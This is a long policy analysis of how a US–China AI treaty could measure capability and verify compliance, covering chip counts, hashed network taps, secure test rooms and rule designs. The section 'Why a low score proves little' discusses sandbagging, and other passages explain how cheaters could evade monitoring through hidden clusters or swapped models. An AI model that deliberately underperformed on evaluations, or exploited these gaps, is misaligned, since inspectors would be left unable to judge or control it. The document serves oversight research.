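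Test questions can also end up in training data, or developers can train for the skills that a well-known test measures. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of downloadable models do this more, which would make those models look closer to the leading models than they are. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks covered one important range of lengths, so one or two more successes could noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon. Most of those 14 were security puzzles or machine-learning tasks, which developers already train for.

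Evaluators can replace an index's old tests and keep the same scale, as long as some models have taken both the old tests and the new ones. A treaty body could keep a store of secret tasks, use some each year and then retire them. Under a capability limit, leaked questions would mainly cause false alarms by inflating scores, as with loss. A developer trying to evade the limit would want its model to do badly on purpose.

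### Tools and test conditions

Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort that evaluators put into getting a model's best performance. The software around a model determines whether it can run programs, search its notes or recover from a mistake, and a larger token budget can add many points. Epoch AI tests many models consistently, but also uses outside results obtained under different conditions. A treaty would have to specify the tools, number of attempts and token budget, and let each developer suggest the setup that suits its model.

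Even two indices built with the same formula can give different scores. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private tests. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic says its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, because few results connect the private tests to the public data. American and Chinese institutes that each built an index from their own tests would have the same problem unless they exchanged enough models or tasks.

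### General and specific tests

| Purpose in a treaty | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which systems to examine | General index | Misses specialised systems |
| Tracking the pace of progress | General index and time horizon | Unequal units |
| Forbidding a particular skill | Tests of that skill | One set of tests for each danger |
| Limiting the automation of AI research | Long research tasks | Judgement is hard to score |

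A general limit covers dangers nobody has thought of, but also many harmless systems. PauseAI, for example, proposes a limit at the level of GPT-4, which has an index score of 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3 27B, both small models that anyone can download, score about 131.

Specific tests suit a "red line", a rule that no system may have a certain ability. Companies already use similar thresholds in their safety policies. For cyberattacks, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how firms specify the point at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. It also says these thresholds can be difficult to set and evaluate. A company can weigh mixed evidence and add a safeguard if in doubt, but a treaty would need an agreed set of tasks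 and a pass mark.

The number of tasks determines how precise a pass mark can be. If a model has an even chance of passing each of 100 independent tasks, its score will usually fall between 40 and 60 per cent. Halving that range requires 400 tasks. With 14 tasks, one extra success adds about 7 percentage points. The parties might therefore set the pass mark well below the level they consider dangerous, and accept that some safe models will fail.

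### Testing before the system exists

Inspectors can test a system only once it exists. By then its developer could already be using it internally, or someone could have stolen it. METR made its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, almost seven weeks before publishing its summary. Testing at that stage can influence a release but cannot prevent the training. Inspectors could test versions saved during a training run, but reinforcement learning near the end might still add the skill they were looking for.

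Developers can use smaller training runs to predict a larger base model's loss well, and sometimes its accuracy on common tests, as Krajewski and colleagues showed. These forecasts are weakest for skills that small models lack. If two small models answer two and four of 200 questions correctly, the difference may be luck, and a developer cannot tell from it where scores will start to rise steeply. The forecasts also leave out most of what post-training adds.

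Forecasts based on past trends have been too low. In 2025 Ho and colleagues found that the best models were gaining 0.55 original units a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. One unit is about 24 index points, so rates within that interval would have raised the leading score from 150 in August 2025 to between 163 and 170 in November 2026. It reached 174, though recalculating the scale may account for part of the difference. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast was that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the forecasts for software engineering were much too low.

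Anthropic's policy threshold partly accounts for this problem by including progress the company expects. According to Cotra, the company said in a securities filing in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Two governments would find such a rule harder to apply, because each would have to accept the other's forecast before there was a system to test.

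## Can one state check another's measurements without learning its secrets?

A rival government has little reason to believe the FLOP totals, losses and test scores that a developer reports unless its inspectors can check them. The best evidence is the model's parameters, training data and code. The developer most wants to protect these too, since anyone who copied the parameters would have the model. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the trade-off between transparency and security in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), and consider it the central political difficulty for some agreements on AI.

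The difficulty is greater for some measures than for others.

| Measure | What inspectors must see | What they can check today | What needs new technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The chips and their delivery records | Declared chips at declared sites | Reliable tracking of every chip |
| Training compute | How long the chips ran and what they did | An upper limit, from chips and running time | Proof of how much each run used |
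| Effective compute | The same, plus the training method | The upper limit on raw FLOP | A confidential comparison of methods |
| Pretraining loss | The base model's predictions on an agreed text | The loss of whatever model the developer supplies | Proof that no saved version does better |
| Test scores | The finished model's answers | The least that the supplied model can do | Proof that the model did its best and is the one in use |

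*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by RAND researchers, breaks the inspectors' task into four questions. Did the developer describe its declared work truthfully? Does that work comply with the rules? Did the declared data centres do anything else? Does the state have data centres that it has not declared? A state that intends to cheat will look for the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false descriptions but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, a careful cheat would hide a data centre, and the chance of catching it would be about 30 per cent.

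### Declarations and chip counts

Inspection would start with declarations. Each state would list its large data centres, the chips in them and their owners, and developers would declare what they used the chips for. The EU, the United States and China already require some self-reporting from AI developers, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that this does not replace outside checks.

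Inspectors could then visit the sites and compare a random sample of chips with the list. If a fraction f of the entries is false, the chance of finding at least one false entry in k checks is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With 1 per cent of entries false, inspectors who make 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding one, whether the state has declared 100,000 chips or ten million. Baker and colleagues suggest following samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, using cameras and hard-to-forge identity marks. Chips sold before the agreement would be harder to trace.

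Inspectors also have to know how fast each chip is. They could not rely on the manufacturer's specifications, because the manufacturer might be colluding with its government. Instead, they could compare the chip's performance with that of a known chip, or remove the layers of the chip being inspected one by one (a modern chip can have up to 100) and scan the circuits.

Governments may find these declarations fairly easy to accept. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, although the information could have helped an attacker. A data centre's location is also much less useful to a competitor than the model inside it. But a chip count shows only how much computation a state could perform, and inspectors need other methods to find out what the state did with its chips.

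### Power and network traffic

Electricity meters can show which chips are running and for how long. Inspectors could then compare the total running time with the time that the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

Suppose 1,000 H100s run for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and the developer declares one training run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP. An H100 can perform at most about 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour with 16-bit numbers. Whether the declared run accounts for all the chip-hours depends on the share of this peak that inspectors think the developer achieved.

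| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained | FLOP that could be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 722,000 | none | none |
| 40% | 632,000 | 88,000 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 50% | 505,000 | 215,000 | 3.8 × 10^23 |

An honest developer with inefficient software would therefore produce the same readings as one that ran efficiently and hid 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 38 times the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. Baker and colleagues put utilisation anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work. They suggest that inspectors assume the best utilisation achievable in practice and help honest developers reach it. Inspectors could also look at how power use varies over time, because different kinds of work produce different patterns. Even so, Baker and colleagues expect such measurements to suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly large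 error.

Data traffic reveals more than electricity use does. A network tap copies the data passing along a cable between computers. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, so a tap that kept everything would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds. Taps would have to record random samples or process the data immediately. Links between individual chips carry about ten times as much, and manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware to make room for taps. Inspectors would also need a way to tell from the samples whether the chips ran only the declared program. Baker and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem.

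A developer would not let a rival take copies of its network traffic. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft posted online for criticism, proposes that only fingerprints of the data leave the building. The fingerprint is a hash, a short number that a computer calculates from a file. Changing any part of the file gives a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. Under this design:

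1. Taps calculate hashes of the traffic and send them to the inspectors, while the developer stores the traffic itself.
2. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random.
3. The developer puts the matching data into a sealed computer system on its own premises.
4. The system recalculates the hashes, examines the data and releases only a result in an agreed format.

The developer cannot rewrite its records after learning which ones the inspectors want, because the new data would not match the old hashes. The draft design, which has not yet been built, would use parts that are already on sale, and its target cost is below 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1 per cent.

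The draft also argues against relying on total FLOP. A total does not show whether a developer used only approved models and only for permitted purposes, so the taps would record enough to identify each pass through a model. But more detailed records bring more false alarms. Cheating can cause a hash mismatch, but so can a software fault or a cosmic ray that flips one bit in memory. The parties would need to agree beforehand how to investigate mismatches, because otherwise a cheater could blame every mismatch on a malfunction.

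### Rerunning part of a declared run

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the code and the data used between them. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and see whether they got the copy saved at the end. Repeating the training would also show how many operations each of these intervals took, which inspectors could compare with the declared FLOP.

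If a run has 10,000 intervals and inspectors repeat 300, they use 3 per cent of the original compute. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, that is 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 21 hours' work for 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. Shorter intervals would reduce the compute needed further, but the developer would have to store more copies.

Sampling works well against a record that is false in many places, but if only one of the 10,000 intervals is false, 300 checks have a 3 per cent chance of including it. Baker and colleagues would therefore add tests that take little computation and can be applied to every interval, such as checking whether the model's weights change abruptly. They would also require training to start from a random point and use the data in a random order, which makes a false history harder to construct. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences. A random order also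 cannot be fixed in advance when the model produces its own data during training, as in much reinforcement learning.

Even honest repetitions of a computation may not match exactly, because results can vary slightly between types of chip and between runs on the same chip. Inspectors would have to allow for this variation without accepting so much that a false record could pass. Baker and colleagues think developers could remove the random part of the variation with little overhead when running a finished model, and that in some training experiments it was small compared with the signs of cheating.

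### A hidden test for a hidden model

In a test of loss or capability, the developer will not hand over its model, and the inspectors will not hand over their questions, because the developer could prepare for them. The model and the questions could instead go into a secure facility that neither side controls alone. Baker and colleagues call the computers inside it a trusted cluster. The inspectors' side supplies and guards the computers, so it knows that they run the test correctly. The developer's side controls everything that leaves the facility, including people, storage devices and radio signals, so it knows that the model stays inside.

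The inspectors could steal no more information than the result contains. A model with 8 billion parameters at 8 bits each contains 6.4 × 10^10 bits. A verdict of "pass" or "fail" contains at most one bit, and a loss reported to four decimal places contains about 14. The model's probability for each token in a 100-million-token text, at 16 bits each, would come to 1.6 × 10^9 bits, so the limit depends heavily on what the rules allow out of the room.

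Human inspectors could learn more by looking at early results and then choosing further questions, but they would leave remembering what they had seen. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually do this work instead, because their memory can be wiped afterwards.

Some chips already offer a version of the secure room called Confidential Computing. Several parties encrypt their data so that only an agreed program can read it, and the chip signs the result to show which program produced it. Britain's AI Security Institute has used the technique in a trial with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Rival states would trust it less than these partners did. Intel counted 55 weaknesses discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind, and American and Chinese inspectors would hesitate to rely on a signature from the other country's chip. The working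 draft proposes having several separately built devices repeat the security-critical calculations and comparing the results, so that the two sides don't need a chip they both trust.

### How warhead inspectors kept a secret

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. A state that promises to dismantle a warhead might put something else in the container. Radiation detectors can identify the contents, but detailed measurements of neutrons and gamma rays also reveal the warhead's design. Engineers therefore placed the detector and its computer behind an information barrier, a sealed enclosure that shows only a green or a red light. The owner must be sure that nothing else gets out, and the inspector must be sure that the light depends on the measurement. One solution is to build several identical devices and let the inspector pick one to use and another to take apart.

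The computer behind the barrier can decide which light to show in two ways. The first is to check attributes, which are general properties that any plutonium weapon of the relevant kind should have. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such a system for plutonium from dismantled weapons, but they never put it into regular use. It was designed to check that the container held plutonium, that there was at most one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239, as in material made for weapons, and that the plutonium exceeded an agreed mass. At Los Alamos in 2000, American scientists showed a Russian delegation a device that also checked the plutonium's age, its symmetry and the absence of oxide.

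The computer can instead compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead known to be genuine. A fake is less likely to pass this test than a check against a short list of attributes, because it has to resemble one particular design in detail. But the template is secret, and the inspector has to believe that the reference warhead was real. Choosing that warhead at random from those on deployed missiles would help, since a state is unlikely to keep fakes on missiles it depends on. Inspectors made a simple comparison of this type under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, when they measured the neutrons coming from a Soviet missile canister to confirm that it held a permitted SS-25 and not a banned SS-20.

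In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to match templates without measuring anything secret. The owner loads each detector in advance with a hidden count, chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total. If a genuine warhead would add 3,200 counts at one position and 4,100 at another, the owner loads 1,800 and 900, so both detectors finish at 5,000. Because the totals for a genuine warhead are the same everywhere, apart from random noise, the inspector learns nothing about its shape. The inspector chooses which set of detectors to use on each object, so the owner cannot prepare a special set for a fake.

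A capability test of an AI model resembles an attribute check. Inspectors test whether the score is below 150 or the loss above 0.70, and any model that meets the condition passes, whatever its design. They need an agreed threshold but no reference model. Checking that a data centre is running a particular approved model is more like matching a template. This is easier with software than with warheads, because copies of a model can be identical to the last bit, which lets inspectors compare hashes, whereas warheads of the same type differ slightly.

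An important limit of the comparison with attributes is that the owner of a dismantled warhead has to show that something is present, while a developer under a capability limit has to show that an ability is absent. It is hard to produce the radiation of weapons plutonium without having any. Arms inspectors have also had to check for absence. Under the START treaties, they used neutron detectors to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear, and they had to consider whether shielding might explain a low reading.

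### Why a low score proves little

Under a capability limit, a system that appears weak can stay in use, avoid closer inspection and conceal its owner's lead. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". Harack and colleagues list it among the open-ended challenges of evaluating models.

A high score is strong evidence of capability as long as the questions have not leaked, since a model is very unlikely to solve hundreds of hard problems that are beyond it. A low score could mean that the model is weak, that the inspectors did not know how to get the best from it, or that it underperformed on purpose. Suppose one in five of the models submitted for testing is above the limit, and models below the limit never score above it, so a high score proves that a model is over. If honest testing misses a tenth of the models above the limit, a low score reduces the chance that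 a model is above it from 20 per cent to 2.4 per cent. If developers can make 80 per cent of those models score low, a low score reduces the chance only to 17 per cent.

The same applies to loss. This problem affects raw compute less because compute doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, although a state can still hide chips or misreport how they were used. Inspectors could use one measure to check another. If a model took 10^25 FLOP to train but scored like one that took 10^23, they would ask for an explanation. The mismatch would justify further inspection but would not prove cheating, because poor training could also account for it.

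Employees are another source of evidence, because the people who build and use a system usually know what it can do. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest having relevant staff regularly visit an office run by the inspectors, so that their employer cannot tell which of them has reported something. Inspectors could also interview staff about a narrow set of agreed subjects. These methods need little new technology, but a government might restrict a secret project to a few loyal people. Projects may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

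### Is the tested model the one in use?

A truthful test is of little use if the developer then runs a different model. The computers in the secure room could calculate a hash of the tested model's parameters and give it to the inspectors. Later, the inspectors could choose some recorded requests from the data centre, run the tested model on them in the secure room and compare its answers with the data centre's. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong suggests keeping tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong adds that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data.

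Changing a single parameter produces a new hash, so a developer that updates its model every week would have to register 52 versions a year. The parties would need a rule for which changes require a new test. The hash of the parameters also doesn't cover the software around the model, which would be recorded separately under the working draft.

Random checks are more likely to catch a substituted model if it answers many requests. If it answers 1 per cent of them, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, but the chance falls to 0.03 per cent if it answers one in a million. A state could therefore use a forbidden model for a few military problems and probably escape notice. Baker and colleagues limit most of their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and acknowledge that a powerful model may be dangerous even when few people use it.

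Inspectors can confirm that a given model ran on a given set of chips, but they cannot use the same method to confirm that a state has no better model elsewhere. They would have to account for nearly all of the state's computing power to do that.

### How ready the methods are

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. That effort would include building simple monitoring devices for data centres and a mutually verified facility for confidential calculations. The estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and AI training spread over many small sites. The five years would end in 2030 only if the effort had begun immediately.

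Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews would be the quickest methods to introduce. They expect states to be able to circumvent the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, and they give no date for that. Security features built into AI chips could eventually give the most exact results, but existing chips may be too insecure for this. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate monitoring devices would avoid that expense, but states might need millions of them.

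Research was still needed in late 2026. On 28 July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. In November, Shih and colleagues, who include Chinese and Western researchers, described three complementary approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They think that finding practical arrangements both governments could accept will take further research and testing involving public authorities and industry.

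### Hidden data centres

All of these methods except intelligence work and reports from staff require inspectors to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten compared monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and concluded that as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first of these to fail. Satellites can reliably recognise data centres above about 10 megawatts, the power used by roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly because such sites need unusually large cooling equipment. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

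How much this matters depends on the treaty's limit. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach the lowest and highest thresholds researchers have proposed for a training ban, assuming 40 per cent utilisation.

| Hidden H100s | Power | Visible to satellites if not disguised | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | yes | 7 hours | 10 months |
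| 10,000 | 10 MW | usually | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | doubtful | 4 weeks | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | no | 10 months | 800 years |

A site too small for satellites to recognise could therefore break MIRI's limit within a month, but could not reach the highest proposed limit soon enough to be useful. Several small sites could also train one model together. If training over long distances becomes efficient, as Harack and colleagues assume, ten sites of 1,000 chips would be as useful as one site of 10,000 and much harder to find.

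The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, in which a program identified every data centre above that size in satellite images and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that the figure applies to sites whose owners are not trying to hide them. They cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide. Electricity records are of limited help, because between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and so do many factories.

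Sales records offer another check. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. If each of those chips matched an H100, they could perform 10^27 FLOP in about a month.

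If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, a state can hide only chips it acquired before the agreement, and that stock will shrink as the chips wear out. But better algorithms will let the same hidden chips train more capable models each year.

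## Which rules could an agreement build on these measures?

Researchers have proposed five main kinds of rule. A treaty could cap training compute and freeze training methods, cap both total compute and speed, limit the share of compute that goes to research, use compute to decide which models to test, or impose duties on large developers. Each rule will misjudge some systems, and the parties will care who gains from the mistakes.

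### A low cap with frozen methods

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and controls the methods used in smaller ones. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must show a new Coalition Technical Body its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing, so either country can block it. The Technical Body can also examine copies of the model during training and order a pause. It may make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

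The list is meant to keep the FLOP count meaningful, because when every large run uses known methods, 10^24 FLOP produces roughly the same capability each year. Besides steady progress in those methods, Scher and colleagues worry that a single invention can suddenly cut the compute needed, as the transformer did (7.2-fold, by one estimate). A different approach to AI might also need far less compute. The draft therefore bans research into such advances as well, since nobody checks the methods used in runs below 10^22 FLOP.

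*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives an informal guess that such a ban would reduce research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, ten years under the ban would erode the limit at most about as much as one year does now. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough to keep track of. But the estimate may be too optimistic, because AI systems may do much, perhaps all, of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. A handful of people with many AI agents could then continue in secret, although they would still need chips to test their ideas.

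Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* gives a reason for the draft's stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. After a small amount of reasoning training, OpenAI's o1 did far better than GPT-4o on science and mathematics tests. Spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the results.

The freeze also has the most serious drawbacks of any part of the plan. Governments would have to forbid research that is now legal and prestigious, perhaps under threat of prison. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and risking the exposure of secrets. The list could also entrench existing hardware. It covers ways of dividing work among chips, so a country with its own chip designs might need its rival's consent for methods that no one else uses.

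The draft also has a gap at run time, because its list leaves out methods that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting, and it sets no limit on inference. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a treaty would have to control inference too once developers had trained AI that could substantially automate AI development. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which suggests that developers are close to that point.

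### Caps on total compute and on speed

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* would allow a thousand times as much training as MIRI would and add a cap on speed. The main attraction is simplicity. Aguirre wants the definition of forbidden development to be "as crisp as possible", and inspectors can work out both quantities from the number of chips, their speed and their running time. A small hidden cluster also matters less when the training limit is this high.

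A speed cap applies to a cluster whether it is training a model or running one, but it limits how many copies of a model can run at once much more than how long each can work. It would not hinder a government that wanted to use heavy inference to solve a few hard problems. The 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples needs 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP per token. Miotti and colleagues propose a cap of 10^19 FLOP/s, and a cluster at that cap, working at a tenth of its peak speed, could produce about 62 million tokens a second with this model. That is enough for 1.2 million agents writing 50 tokens a second each, or for one of AISI's 100-million-token attempts every 1.6 seconds.

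The limit on the number of agents applies to each cluster separately. A party with a hundred clusters, each just below the cap, could run almost a hundred times as many agents as the cap allows, because agents on separate tasks don't need fast connections between them. To limit the total number of agents in a country, negotiators would need a national cap, which would require a nearly complete count of the country's chips. Without a research ban, the parties would also have to lower both the cluster cap and the national cap repeatedly.

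### Limits on the share of compute

Dean and Larsen would limit the share of its compute that a company uses to make AI more capable, which avoids having to compare models. In their example, a company devotes 64 per cent of its compute to capability research and another 2 per cent to customer work that it then uses for training. Pacing development this way cuts the total from 66 to 20 per cent. The share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, and the share for other research, such as safety, rises from 4 to 11 per cent.

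The company would use AI and human reviewers to classify each logged computing job. Its public report would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as non-capability work, so outsiders could challenge the labels. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover and would use the time to negotiate something more lasting.

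Companies could begin this kind of reporting without any agreed test of capability. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every restriction on research needs such reporting anyway, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. There is also some evidence that limiting research compute would slow progress. METR attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reduces that share to less than half after accounting for growth in research compute.

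Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Cutting research compute from 66 to 20 per cent of total compute, with labour unchanged, would reduce the pace of progress to 58 per cent of its former level. If AI agents did all the labour and ran on the same restricted compute, the pace would fall to 30 per cent.

Deciding what counts as capability research is the hard part. Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather include harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, and would ignore activities that use very little compute (*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*). Companies' records of how they use research compute are still rough. Anthropic's estimate that safety received about 6 per cent of its research compute relies on best-effort labels for a single week, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation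 of Frontier Compute* (2026).

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but claim that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If this means 6 per cent of the company's total compute, a company that reported using 20 per cent of its compute for research could be using 26 per cent, which is 30 per cent more than it declared. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any one detail, so the figure is a target for auditors to test.

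AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests minimum shares instead, for example 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would then be paying for research that its competitors could also use. But companies might keep their best models and methods out of the safety work to avoid revealing them.

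A fixed share also becomes less restrictive as total compute grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that total compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a company that cut its research share from 66 to 20 per cent would be back to its original amount of research compute after about ten months. AI Futures Project adds that most of the extra time gained from a constant share comes while AI is relatively weak, when slowing down matters less. It would use a capability index to adjust the shares, but that brings back the problem of comparing models and gives companies a reason to make their models score low.

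An agreement could also impose a delay, such as allowing AI research only with models at least nine months old. Inspectors would need to know a model's age but not its capability. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider compute caps about as good as delays or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a delay has more effect in the long run.

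### Compute as a trigger for tests

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty in which crossing a compute threshold triggers an examination. Auditors would check the model and the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The strongest argument for this design is that a false alarm subjects the developer only to an examination.

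An agreement needs a rule for inconclusive tests. Britain's institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A rule that lets developers continue unless inspectors prove danger allows whoever is ahead to keep going. Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023 that developers stop until they prove safety, but a rival's inspectors could then delay a project by raising doubts. The threshold also has to be low enough to catch models that become dangerous only when they run for a long time.

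IFP proposes a conditional form of pacing with a threshold for the automation of AI research. Companies that crossed it would have an incentive to move resources from risky research to other uses, such as serving customers. This would postpone the burden of a share limit until there was evidence of danger, but inspectors would have to recognise that evidence in time.

### Duties for large developers

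Governments can also regulate the company instead of the model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, reserves its strictest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for rules that apply to the developer. Such rules can cover everything a company does, including experiments and models it never releases, and do not depend on how any one model works.

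But money is a poor unit for a treaty between rivals. A military laboratory has no revenue, and a state-owned supplier can sell it chips below cost. If a treaty covered developers that spend more than $1 billion a year, it would cover a project with 2,000 researchers at $300,000 each and $500 million of computing, which costs $1.1 billion. With salaries of $100,000, the same project would cost $700 million and would not be covered. A government could also divide a project among several companies to keep each one below the threshold. Size is therefore more useful for deciding whom to inspect than for limiting what they may build, and a treaty would have to list state laboratories by name.

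### Four systems under the five rules

The table shows how the rules apply to the sparse and looped models described earlier, to the 8-billion-parameter model running for days on one problem, and to a model trained on analogue chips. It uses a speed cap of 10^19 FLOP/s and a trigger threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

| Rule | Sparse model | Looped model | Small model, run for long | Analogue chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
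| 10^24 cap and approved methods | over the cap | over the cap | permitted with approval | cap applies, monitoring may not |
| Caps on total and speed | permitted | permitted | permitted | depends on what counts as an operation |
| 20% share for research | no limit on the model | no limit on the model | no limit on the model | depends on the conversion ratio |
| Tests above 10^24 | tested | tested | not tested | depends on what counts as an operation |
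| Duties for large developers | covered if the developer is large | same | same | same |

The clearest error in MIRI's cap is that it forbids the looped model but allows a dense model that predicts text about as well. The cap can also be too lenient. If the developer of the sparse model trained it on 5 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, training would take 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the cap, and would probably produce a better model than a dense design with the same compute. A list of established methods could correct this by excluding very sparse designs, but it would probably include them because many current models are sparse.

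The draft's definition of AI chips leaves a gap for analogue chips. The cap applies to their operations, but the draft defines AI chips as a subset of chips made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. Designers can build analogue chips with older processes, such as 40 nanometres. A large cluster of these older-process chips would arguably not have to be in a monitored facility, so inspectors might never learn that a run had broken the cap. The drafters could close the gap by defining AI chips by what they can do.

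Share limits handle unusual hardware better, as long as a company uses one type of chip for everything, because the conversion ratio then cancels out. But if it does research on analogue chips and uses ordinary ones to serve customers, a low rating for the analogue chips understates research's share of its computing. The small model is a problem for every rule except the last. Under a share limit, a government could run it on military problems all day without using any of its research allowance.

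### Who gains from the errors

| Error | Rules affected | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time compute doesn't count | training caps, triggers | the party with more chips |
| A teacher model's compute doesn't count | training caps, triggers | the party that is behind and can copy |
| FLOP counts underrate sparse models | training caps, triggers | the party with the best sparse designs |
| FLOP counts overrate looped models | training caps, triggers | parties that use other designs |
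| The ratio underrates a type of chip | speed caps, share limits | whoever uses that chip for research |
| Costs differ between countries | duties based on spending | the party with lower costs |

At present, the United States would gain most if an agreement mismeasured run-time compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that it has nine times as much AI compute as China. If a treaty held both countries to the same training cap but didn't limit inference, the United States could run nine times as many copies of an equally capable model. China would gain more if the agreement left out teacher models. The AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States.

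Limiting the United States and China to the same percentage of their compute would not equalise their research. If each limited capability research to 20 per cent of its compute, the American share would still be 1.8 times China's entire stock. Parrack therefore thinks the United States can slow down without giving up its real advantage, which is compute rather than a lead of a few months. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place.

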